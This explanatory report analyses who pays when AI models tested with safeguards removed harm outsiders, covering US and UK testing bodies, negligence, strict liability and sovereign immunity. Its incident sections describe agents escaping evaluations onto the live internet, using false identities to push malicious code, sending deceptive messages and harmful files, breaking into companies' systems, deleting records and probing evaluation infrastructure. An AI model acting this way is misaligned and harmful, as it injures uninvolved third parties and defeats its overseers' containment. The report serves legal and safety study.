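# Liability limits for developers of dangerous AI systems under government-sanctioned testing

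## What is government-sanctioned testing of dangerous AI systems, and who can be hurt by it?

Governments now test advanced AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The public institute or agency responsible for such a test is called the testing body. The best-known testing bodies are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and a small centre inside the US Commerce Department. The American centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Developers hand over their models voluntarily, often before release and often without the protections built into the versions that customers use.

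The purpose of testing is to find dangers early, but a test can injure people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, AI systems under test at AISI acted over the open internet against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no resulting harm. Any loss would have fallen on the developer, the testing body, a contractor or the outsider, meaning a person or organisation harmed by a test it took no part in. Who pays depends partly on who controlled what during the test, and partly on any rule or promise that limits the developer's share.

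### How a test can do harm before any release

A language model by itself only produces text. To find out what it could do to a network, testers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue for many steps without human input. They then give the agent a task. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are realistic simulated networks, where an agent might have to find a protected piece of data.

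Publicly released models have safeguards. Some come from training, which makes the model inclined to refuse certain requests, and others are separate filters, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous activity. A test run with the filters on measures the filters as much as the model, because a blocked request reveals little about what the model could do for a criminal who got around the filter or a state that stole the model. Testing bodies therefore want the safeguards reduced, and it is hard to see how else anyone would measure the upper limit of what a model can do. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can switch off developers' cyber classifiers itself.

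The drawback is that one barrier is removed during the test. Protection then depends on the test environment, which includes the isolation of the computers, the limits on their network connection, the wording of the task, and the people monitoring the test. None of these depends on whether the developer has released the model. An agent with an open network connection can reach a hospital from a government computer just as it can from a customer's.

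A leak could also cause harm if someone stole a model with its safeguards off, or a file of working attack methods, from the testers. The US order described below makes government access subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, presumably to prevent such leaks. The 2026 incidents involved agents acting on outside systems, and none is known to have involved a leak.

A different problem arises when a test wrongly clears a model and a customer misuses it after release. The damage then results from the release, and the injured outsider's complaint is about a product on the market. The liability questions specific to testing concern damage done during the test or through what the testers hold.

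### Who controls the model, the computers and the instructions

Four arrangements are possible, and they put the means of preventing an accident in different hands.

| Arrangement | The model and its safeguards | The computers | The instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run test | Developer supplies the model; testing body asks for reduced safeguards or switches them off | Testing body's own, or hired | Testing body |
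| Test by a hired contractor | Developer supplies the model at the testing body's request; contractor operates it | Contractor's | Contractor, following the testing body's brief |
| Developer's test under official supervision | Developer | Developer's | Developer, with a public body requesting, approving or supervising the test |
| Purely private test | Developer, sometimes with a contractor of its own | Developer's or its contractor's | Developer or its contractor |

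A government-run test is one that a public body carries out, even on rented machines. A government-sanctioned test is one that a public body requests, approves or supervises but someone else carries out, such as a contractor it hires or a developer it supervises. A private test remains private even if the developer later sends the results to a government or hires a contractor that also works for one.

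Real tests will blur these distinctions. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and gives the testing body network access may still be able to monitor the test and stop it, but one that hands over a copy can do neither. An outsider who is attacked cannot see these arrangements, or tell that the attack began in a government laboratory, until somebody admits it.

### The American system

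The United States has two channels for testing, and no law requires developers to take part in either. One is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides in consultation with other officials which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

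Developers of such models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners". Summaries often shorten this to 30 days before release, which is imprecise because a developer may serve selected partners for some time before the public. The order also bars reading its testing provisions as authority for a compulsory licence or pre-clearance scheme.

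The order does not address who pays if a test goes wrong. Under its closing provisions, it creates no right enforceable against the United States, its agencies or its employees. An injured outsider could not base a claim on the order, nor could a developer rely on it for protection. Both would have to look to other law, which the order does not change.

The details are in a framework that the White House has kept private (Fortune, 2026). A critic at the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling", and it leaves outsiders unable to check what precautions the government expects. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials previewed the framework on 4 August to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, were exempt at that point, though officials were considering including them.

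It is debatable how voluntary the system is. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) read the order as voluntary in form but noted how much permanent machinery it sets up. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, the controls effectively forced Anthropic to disable both models for all customers worldwide. The controls did not come from the order's testing provisions, but a developer that saw their effect might reasonably doubt that it can turn down an invitation to be tested. A court or legislature deciding who should carry the risk may want to know whether the developer had a real choice.

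The other channel is the Commerce Department's centre, CAISI. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier, renegotiated partnerships. Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. How such agreements deal with losses depends on their contract terms, which the announcement did not describe.

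The centre has little power. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), no one in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to it. By then the Commerce Department had removed a web page about the May agreements, and the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), found in November that the centre had no permanent head and $10 million a year to spend, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. For outsiders, the lack of publication matters more than the budget, because the victim of an accident has few ways of learning where the damage came from if the testing body publishes nothing about its tests.

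### The British institute and its test of July 2026

AISI also lacks regulatory powers and works through voluntary arrangements with developers. It has eight times as much money as its American counterpart by the Associated Press' reckoning, or almost six times by Transformer's, and it publishes a good deal. It has tested models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities since at least 2024, and has run joint evaluations with the American centre. In its early days, AISI argued that a state body should do this work because government evaluators can draw on national-security information and expertise. AISI shares its findings with developers and security agencies, and Transformer noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had credited it with finding vulnerabilities in their 2026 models.

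The July 2026 incident happened during what AISI describes as a routine exercise. Its staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and they tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs, including 43 of Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They deliberately left internet access on, both to let agents download tools and to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. They also deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

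In 10 of the 122 runs, agents left the exercise and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent deceptive messages and harmful files to private individuals, one of whom became suspicious and opened the code only inside a secure environment.

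By subtraction, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were bad, or about one in five, but this rate is a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used material it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Some faulty task prompts also gave the agent the false impression that it could not succeed within the limits of the exercise. But agents also went outside the exercise in other runs, where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

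AISI had chosen to open the internet connection, and no agent broke out of its isolated environment or attacked AISI's own systems. An alarm on unusual outgoing traffic alerted the security team on 28 July, and staff ended all runs within an hour. AISI openly admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, had not specifically told the agents to stay away from real people, and had not reconsidered its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. A lawyer for anyone who had suffered a loss would have started with these admissions. Because they concern AISI's precautions, they would be of limited use in a claim against Anthropic or OpenAI unless the developers knew something about their models that AISI did not.

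AISI, whose own conduct is in question, reported that some of the actions had limited real-world effects but that its investigation had identified no harm. It has published enough detail to make this conclusion plausible, and it plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI also said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code, which would have put everyone who installed the software at risk.

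### Private tests that did cause damage

The clearer examples of damage come from tests without government involvement. Anthropic (2026) has disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real third parties' systems during pre-release cyber evaluations. One outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, built all the evaluations involved. In one incident, the model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, the model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

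As at AISI, the models ran without their cyber safeguards. But here the internet connection was left open by mistake, through a misconfiguration. According to its prompts, the model had no internet access. A claimant would therefore have to challenge a deliberate decision in the AISI case but an error in this one.

Anthropic has also changed its view of the cause. In July it regarded the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had played down evidence that their surroundings were real, though it still held that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Both explanations can be true, which complicates liability, because the developer is responsible for the fault in the model but the contractor may be responsible for the fault in the environment.

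The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, also arose from private testing. OpenAI stated in July 2026 that its own models were responsible, and Paubox (2026), a company blog, traces the incident to a run of a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym. The same firm could, however, take part in both private and public testing. AISI, for example, has researched cyber evaluation with an outside firm, Irregular. Such a firm could work for a developer on one job and with a public institute on another, and whether an injured outsider is compensated may depend on which job caused the harm.

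### One claim for $400 million

A hypothetical case makes the possible rules easier to compare. A public institute wants to know how much damage a developer's unreleased model could do to a large network. At the institute's request, the developer supplies a version with reduced safeguards. The institute's staff write the task and run the test on a contractor's servers. During one run, the model reaches the internet and disables the network of a hospital group that does not know about the test. The loss comes to $400 million.

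Since the institute's own staff carry out the test, this is a government-run test on hired computers. The developer made the model and removed its safeguards at the institute's request, the institute wrote the instructions, and the contractor ran the machines. The facts so far do not establish who was careless, or whether anyone was. The sum is 40 times the American centre's annual funding, so a testing body of that size could not pay it out of its own budget.

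Suppose the hospital group sues the developer for the full $400 million. To recover it, the group must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and that the developer breached that duty and thereby caused the loss. If the developer took reasonable care, the group recovers nothing from the developer. Under strict liability, the developer would be liable for the harm regardless of the care it took.

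A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a party must pay for harm it has caused. With a cap of $100 million, the hospital group could prove its whole case and still collect only a quarter of its loss from the developer. An immunity bars the claim altogether, so the developer pays nothing even if it was grossly careless. The hospital group could still sue the contractor or the institute, unless they are also immune.

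A safe harbour protects a party from some liability, but only if the party meets stated conditions. A law might, for instance, protect a developer that had told the institute about every dangerous tendency it knew of in the model. A claim against that developer would fail or be reduced, depending on how the legislature wrote the rule, while a developer that had withheld something would face the claim in full.

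An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's liability, here by the government to cover the developer's. It does not change the hospital group's claim. The group still has to win its case, and if it does, it is still entitled to $400 million, but the government bears the cost in the developer's place. An indemnity can cost the developer the same amount as a cap. If the law caps the developer's liability at $100 million, or if the government promises to cover everything above $100 million, the developer pays $100 million. The hospital group bears the remaining $300 million under the cap, unless it can recover from someone else, while taxpayers pay it under the indemnity.

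## What care must a developer take before and during a government test?

The hospital group in the $400 million example would most likely sue the developer for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The legal analysis site Lawfare describes negligence as the general default among American liability rules. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award compensation, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls negligence the only sort of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Product liability, the stricter regime for defective goods, would probably not help the hospital group. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan also points out that product liability misses many harms that occur without a commercial sale or distribution, and lending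 an unreleased model to a public institute is not a sale.

Besides duty, breach and causation, the group must prove that its loss is of a kind for which courts award damages.

### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Whether a developer owes a duty of care depends partly on the kind of damage. A developer whose work creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury owes reasonable care to the people at risk, so a patient harmed because the outage delayed an operation would easily establish a duty. The hospital group's own claim is weaker because, as Ramakrishnan explains, American negligence law recognises a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Much of the $400 million would consist of cancelled procedures, overtime and the cost of rebuilding systems. The group could argue that a disabled server is damaged property, but a court might disagree, in which case the developer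 could owe the group very little even if it had been careless.

Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black-hole" and wants courts to close it. Under his proposal, developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as hacking a hospital. He defines the duty in terms of release, so a court might have to extend it to cover a model that the developer has only lent out for testing.

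The same uncertainty affects other possible claimants. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) lists the employees of a hacked company, customers whose data leaked, and even shareholders. Most of them would have suffered no physical injury.

The harm must also have been foreseeable, and the events of 2026 have helped claimants on this point. An English-law commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, carried by the legal news site Mondaq, noted that OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented" while expecting such incidents to become more common. It raised the question of whether the next escape would be foreseeable even if the first was not. A court could well reason that way. Hawthorne (2026) reports in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that leaders of prominent AI companies have themselves said that even the best safeguards may not stop agents from acting without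 authorisation, and that third parties may be harmed. The developer could still reply that nobody could have predicted this route to this hospital. But the communication scholar Martin Hilbert argues that being unable to predict every output does not erase responsibility for known kinds of failure, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*.

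Breach is likely to be the hardest step. Law professor Ryan Calo said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that plaintiffs would probably have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Axios added that this is difficult while norms about reasonable AI safety are still forming. The obvious allegation in the hospital case is that the developer should never have reduced the safeguards. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, considered the same allegation against OpenAI in a Transformer opinion piece, *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (July 2026). He thought it was Hugging Face's strongest argument, but he doubted that reducing the safeguards was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew then and could expect to learn.

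American judges often explain breach with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose watching the test continuously would have cost $200,000 and removed a one-in-1,000 chance of the $400 million outage. The expected loss is $400,000, so it was careless not to watch.

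This calculation must also include the value of the test. Cutting the agent off from the internet, for example, would limit what the institute could learn about the model's behaviour with real tools, and that loss is hard to value reliably in dollars. Protecting the public is a good reason to run the test, but it does not excuse a developer for skipping a cheap precaution that would have left the results intact. At AISI, the alarm came three days after the first unauthorised action, and an earlier alarm would have sacrificed little of scientific value.

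Even a clear standard does little to help a claimant who cannot find out what happened. According to Weil, Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model behind them. OpenAI identified it five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque. In a government-run test, the developer, the institute and the contractor would each hold part of the evidence, and some of it might be classified.

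Ramakrishnan proposes letting a plaintiff reach the jury by showing that the model plainly malfunctioned, without further proof of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would then have to prove that it had been careful. Courts already allow a similar inference in some accident cases. In the hospital case, though, the inference is less convincing than it would be against a company whose released chatbot defrauded a customer. The institute asked for a model with reduced safeguards, so it could not expect the model to behave as safely as a released one. Somebody probably made a mistake, but it may have been a badly written task or an open connection, neither of which the developer controlled.

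The hospital group must also prove causation, meaning that it would have escaped some or all of the loss if the developer had taken care. The developer will argue that the institute's instructions and the contractor's network were the real causes. That argument does not automatically defeat the claim, because several careless parties can all be legal causes of one loss, and a developer cannot easily avoid liability by blaming a mistake by the institute that it should have foreseen. If a jury put 25 per cent of the fault for the $400 million loss on the developer, it would owe $100 million in a state where each defendant pays only its own share, but could owe the full $400 million in a state where each defendant is liable for the whole sum. The award might be smaller if the hospital group had neglected its own security.

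### An agent is not an employee

The group would have a much easier case if one of the developer's employees had done the hacking. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and instructed them with care. Weil explains that this does not extend to AI agents, because an AI system is not an employee and, since it is not a legal person, has no legal duties to breach. The main American hacking statute applies to those who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, and its drafters had humans in mind. The English-law commentary on Mondaq makes the same point about Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which refers to a "person". The agent has therefore committed no legal wrong for which the developer could be held liable in its place.

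Developers cannot use this as a complete defence everywhere. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a California statute signed in October 2025 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence of a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and the claimant's own fault. The statute does not create strict liability, so the hospital group would still have to prove carelessness.

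Weil also considers what would happen if legislators or judges did treat an AI agent as capable of committing a tort. He compares the agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer is too rough while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, a high score on a test, so on this view OpenAI would probably be liable. If they had been pursuing an unintended goal acquired in training, OpenAI would probably not be liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic and detour", the legal term for leaving work for private purposes.

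This would be an odd basis for AI liability, because a developer would escape responsibility for a model with dangerous goals of its own, which is arguably the worst failure a developer could be responsible for. The analogy also fits a government-run test poorly. In the hospital case, the institute wrote the task and directed the agent, so if the agent resembles anybody's employee, it resembles the institute's, at least during the test. Treating agents as employees might therefore shift the hospital group's claim from the developer to a public body that may be harder to sue.

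Ramakrishnan opposes vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for another's wrong, because he sees serious conceptual and normative difficulties in applying it to these models. Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI development and supports the principle behind bills in Rhode Island and New York. Under that principle, a developer should be liable, regardless of its care, if an agent does something that would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor an intermediary intended it or was negligent. A federal bill reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) would make both operators and developers liable for hacking by agents.

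The principle works less well for government tests than for ordinary customers. If the institute was negligent, the developer is not automatically liable, and the hospital group must instead prove that the developer was careless. If the institute is also immune, the group may recover nothing, even though everyone agrees that a human who did what the agent did would have had to pay. A legislature could avoid this by keeping the developer liable whenever the negligent user cannot be sued, but that would make the developer pay for the government's mistakes.

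Weil's other proposals concern losses too large for the developer to pay. He would require developers to carry liability insurance from the time they begin using a model internally, or perhaps earlier, because rules that start at public release come too late for accidents in testing. For risks too large to insure, he would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the claimant's loss, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer created. That would be a considerable change, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, and a court would have difficulty finding either in a developer that cooperated openly with a public institute. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published in October, Weil (2026) called for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for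 catastrophic risks.

### Is testing a hazardous model abnormally dangerous?

American courts apply strict liability to a few activities that remain dangerous even when people are careful, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. They call these activities abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. If courts treated testing a model with its safeguards off the same way, the hospital group would not have to prove that the developer breached its duty of care.

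The second edition of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, gives six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. A court considers whether the risk of harm is high, whether the harm is likely to be great, whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, whether the activity is uncommon, whether it is inappropriate to its surroundings, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* applies these factors to the incidents of 2026. The third edition's test is narrower. The activity must be one that is not in common use, and it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

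Weil thinks the Hugging Face break-in shows why frontier AI development qualifies for strict liability. OpenAI had written rules forbidding such conduct, trained its models to follow them, and put the models in an isolated environment with tightly restricted network access. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. If these precautions were reasonable, the remaining risk is the kind that strict liability is for. Porcaro (2026) adds in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what a careful developer would have done. Tests with reduced safeguards are also uncommon, since only a few organisations have the models or the access to run them.

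Porcaro admits that his argument is not a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, and the known incidents involved data and credentials. The hospital example supports him better, because disabling a hospital's network can injure patients. If it did, a judge would not have to extend the doctrine much.

The requirement that care cannot eliminate the risk is a more serious obstacle to strict liability, and the incidents differ on this point. Both Anthropic's private tests and AISI's exercise lacked basic precautions. If closing a connection or watching a screen would have prevented the harm, the problem is ordinary carelessness, which negligence law can handle. This makes it hard to accept Mondaq's view that the AISI incident is the clearer case for strict liability. OpenAI's incident supports Weil better, because isolation was in place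 and failed.

Usefulness alone does not settle whether AI makers should face strict liability. Critics also object that courts would be penalising something useful, and Calo doubts that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. But dynamite is useful too, and Bryan Choi, a law professor quoted in DT Next's *Product liability*, notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on aviation in its early days.

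Ramakrishnan has a better version of the objection. A developer captures only part of the benefit its models bring to others, but under strict liability it would pay for all of the harm, so it might hold back work that is worth doing. This objection is especially strong for a government test, where most of the benefit is public and the developer may earn nothing from taking part. Weil would reply that a developer facing the full cost has a reason to find the cheapest way of reducing the risk. Anat Lior, who like Weil supports strict liability, says in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that the approach is not currently popular. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, proposes applying it only to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

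How a court defines the activity could matter as much as whether it is dangerous. Weil defines it as frontier AI development, which makes the developer the defendant. Porcaro suggests making the model's hosting provider and its user each liable for the whole loss. In the hospital case, those would be the contractor, whose servers ran the model, and the institute, and the developer might not be strictly liable at all. A court that classed only the test as abnormally dangerous would probably look first to whoever carried it out.

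Under present law, the hospital group could add a strict-liability claim but should not depend on it. The claim would be most likely to succeed if patients had been hurt and the model had defeated an isolation system that experts considered sound.

### What the developer must tell the institute

A developer still has a duty of care when the government is involved in a test, but that involvement changes what the duty requires. In a government-run test, the developer doesn't control the instructions or the network, but it knows the model, and the institute needs that knowledge to set up the test safely.

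Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes a possible commercial claim against a vendor that failed to warn its customers about the foreseeable risks of letting an agent operate autonomously, such as the agent entering other people's systems. A testing body that receives a model with reduced safeguards needs such a warning at least as much as a customer does. A careful developer would presumably tell the testing body about any earlier attempts by the model to leave a test environment, what the missing safeguards used to prevent, and how it isolates the model in its own tests. It would also report what it learns during the test. For example, an institute testing the same models as Anthropic would have wanted to hear immediately that Anthropic had come to see those models as reckless.

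A developer's failure to warn may not be enough to make it liable. Courts often excuse a supplier from warning an expert about something the expert already knows, and testing bodies know a good deal. Porcaro mentions that AISI reported in July that one model had tried to breach its evaluation infrastructure to find answers to an impossible task. The hospital group would also have to show that the institute would have acted on the warning. If the institute would have left the connection open anyway, the developer's silence did not cause the loss.

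### When the government asked for the safeguards to be removed

A developer that reduces safeguards at a public institute's request can defend itself against a charge of carelessness much better than one that does so for its own convenience, because the institute has a legitimate reason to ask. But as long as participation is voluntary, the developer can ask how the institute will contain the model and can decline if the answer is poor.

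For this reason, the most promising negligence claim would probably concern the handover. Ramakrishnan counts carelessly entrusting others with a dangerous but non-defective model among the harms that negligence law can cover and more specialised rules may miss. If the developer knew that the institute planned an open connection with no live monitoring, and delivered the model without objecting, the group could argue that the developer entrusted something dangerous to a party that was not ready for it. If the institute had described sound precautions and then failed to use them, the institute would be mostly at fault. Whether the group could recover damages from the institute would depend on the government's legal protections.

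The answer also changes if the developer keeps the model on its own servers during the test, because the developer may then be able to see the agent leave the exercise and stop it. If it can, it has a duty to use that ability sensibly. If it watched an attack on a hospital continue, pointing out that the institute wrote the task would be a weak excuse.

### Is following an approved protocol a defence?

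If the developer instead runs the test itself and exactly follows a protocol that the institute has approved, that probably should not be enough to prove reasonable care. Under the usual American rule, obeying a safety regulation is evidence of reasonable care but not proof, because a regulation may set only a minimum. It would be strange to give a voluntary protocol more weight than a binding regulation.

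There is still an argument for giving developers a full defence when they follow an institute's advice. The institute may have national-security information that the developer lacks, and a developer that can be sued for following expert public advice may prefer to stay out of the programme. A full defence would also let the developer know its legal position in advance.

The institute can approve only what it understands, and it learns much of that from the developer. A developer that kept quiet about a dangerous tendency could obtain approval for a protocol that didn't address it, then cite the approval in its defense against the hospital. Protocols also become outdated quickly, as AISI's policy on internet access did. An outsider might be unable to check whether a developer had complied with the American framework, because the framework is unpublished.

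Courts would therefore do better to treat approval as evidence, and its weight should depend on what the institute knew. If the institute knew all the relevant facts when it examined the network connection, a court should hesitate to call that connection careless later. Approval should count for little on a risk the developer concealed. A legislature that wanted to offer a complete defence could make it a safe harbour conditional on full disclosure.

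### The voluntary practices of October 2026

Until recently, a court would have had little official guidance on how to test an agent safely. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents act without instructions and get around an operator's controls. The agencies were the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISSI. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. CISA, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, said they were aimed particularly at advanced agents run with reduced safeguards before deployment, a description that fits the hospital case almost exactly.

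The document says that it is not legal guidance, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that its practices will become the benchmark for judging whether AI design and deployment are reasonable. That seems likely, because a claimant needs a standard to cite and there are few others. Members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so a developer could not easily dismiss them as the work of officials unfamiliar with the technology.

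The practices would help the hospital group on several weak points in its case. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls, which makes it difficult to claim after October 2026 that an escape was unforeseeable. They also call for organisations to preserve records and notify parties whose systems an agent has compromised. An operator that followed this advice would tell the hospital group that a test had caused its outage and give it much of the evidence it needed to sue.

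A developer could also use the practices in its defense, by showing that it followed them. But because they are voluntary guidance, they can only be evidence for or against the developer, and a court should be careful about applying them to accidents that happened before they were published, including those of July 2026. CAISSI's role in writing them is also somewhat awkward, because it tests models itself and has now helped write the standard by which a court may judge its own tests.

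The practices are meant mainly for whoever trains or evaluates the agent. If the developer runs the test under official supervision, any departure from them would count directly against the developer. In the hospital case, the institute and its contractor filled that role, so the hospital group could use the practices to show that the test was badly run and still have only a weak claim against the developer.

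## Can the government or its testing contractor be made to pay?

The institute in the hospital case wrote the task and directed the agent, so it looks like the natural party to sue for the $400 million. But if it is an American federal body, the hospital group faces sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim for property damage, injury or death that a federal employee carelessly caused at work. The United States is then liable roughly as a private employer would be under the law of the state where the mistake occurred.

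The institute's small budget would not prevent payment, because the Treasury pays most awards under the Act from a permanent fund. Before suing, the hospital group must send the agency a written claim for a stated sum within two years of when it knew, or should have known, of the damage and its cause. If the agency refuses or does not answer within six months, the group can sue in federal court, where a judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The group cannot sue the institute's staff personally for carelessness at work.

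Because the Act applies state law, the hospital group faces the same doubts about recovering purely financial losses as in its claim against the developer. An AI agent is not a federal employee, so the group must also base its claim on a careless act or omission by the staff, such as leaving a network connection open.

### Policy choices and broken rules

The biggest obstacle is the Act's exception for claims that challenge a "discretionary function or duty". Congress did not want judges to second-guess policy decisions through damages suits, so the exception protects those decisions even when officials made them badly.

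The Supreme Court set out the test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about an infant who caught polio from an oral vaccine. A court first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action. If one did, the official had no choice and the exception does not apply. Otherwise, the court asks whether the official's choice was the kind that involves weighing public policy. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving safety data that their own rules required, and the Court let the claim go ahead.

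In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), which concerned regulators who had become involved in running a troubled savings bank, the Court held that the exception covers day-to-day decisions as well as high-level planning. The government does not have to show that the official thought about policy, only that the decision was open to policy analysis. The exception does not cover an official's careless driving on government business, because driving decisions have nothing to do with policy.

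The hospital group might complain that the institute chose to test the model with reduced safeguards. Unless a rule fixed the level of safeguards, the staff had a choice, and it involved weighing what the government would learn about a dangerous model against the risk to outsiders. The exception would almost certainly defeat this claim, even if most experts thought the institute should have left some filters on. If anything, the informal reporting to the White House that the Associated Press described would help the American centre present its choices as policy.

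Now suppose the institute had a written rule that testers must disconnect every machine from the internet before starting such an agent, and a tester left one connected. The rule left the tester no choice, so the exception does not apply. The hospital group still has to prove carelessness, causation and damage, but a broken safety rule is good evidence of carelessness.

Much depends on how the testing rules are worded. A rule that testers "should consider" disconnecting machines where practical leaves them a choice. The voluntary practices of October 2026 would remove that choice only if the institute adopted them as binding rules. The institute is therefore easier to sue if it writes strict rules for itself than if it writes vague ones, which is a poor incentive for a body that handles dangerous models.

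The hard cases lie in between. A decision not to pay for live monitoring looks like a policy choice about resources, but a tester's failure to look at an alarm that was already sounding hardly seems like one. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the exception would not protect a prison inspector who missed a worn cable on an exercise machine out of laziness or inattention. Other courts have read the exception more generously. The Supreme Court could have clarified its limits in *Martin v. United States* (2025), after FBI agents raided the wrong house, but sent that part of the case back to the appeals court.

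Secrecy could defeat even a good claim. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued under the Act after their civilian husbands died in the crash of a bomber on a flight to test secret electronic equipment. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report. When the report became public decades later, it contained evidence of poor maintenance but no details of the secret equipment. A hospital group trying to find out whether a classified AI test broke a classified isolation rule could face the same refusal.

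### No strict liability for the United States

The Act covers only negligent or otherwise wrongful conduct, and the Supreme Court has held that this excludes strict liability. It ruled this way in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), after government fertiliser exploded in Texas City and killed more than 500 people, and again in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), when a North Carolina couple claimed for damage from a military sonic boom.

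Porcaro's argument that advanced AI is ultrahazardous would therefore be useless against a federal institute. If a court accepted it, the private parties to a test could be liable even if they were careful, while the institute that designed the test would pay only if somebody proved its staff were careless. That difference is hard to defend in a government-run test, where the institute has the most control over the danger.

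### The contractor's defences

The hospital group might do better suing the contractor whose servers ran the model. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes contractors from its definition of a government employee, so the United States does not normally pay for a contractor's carelessness. For the same reason, the Act's exceptions do not directly protect contractors. Contractors rely instead on two judge-made defences, both of which the Supreme Court read narrowly in 2026.

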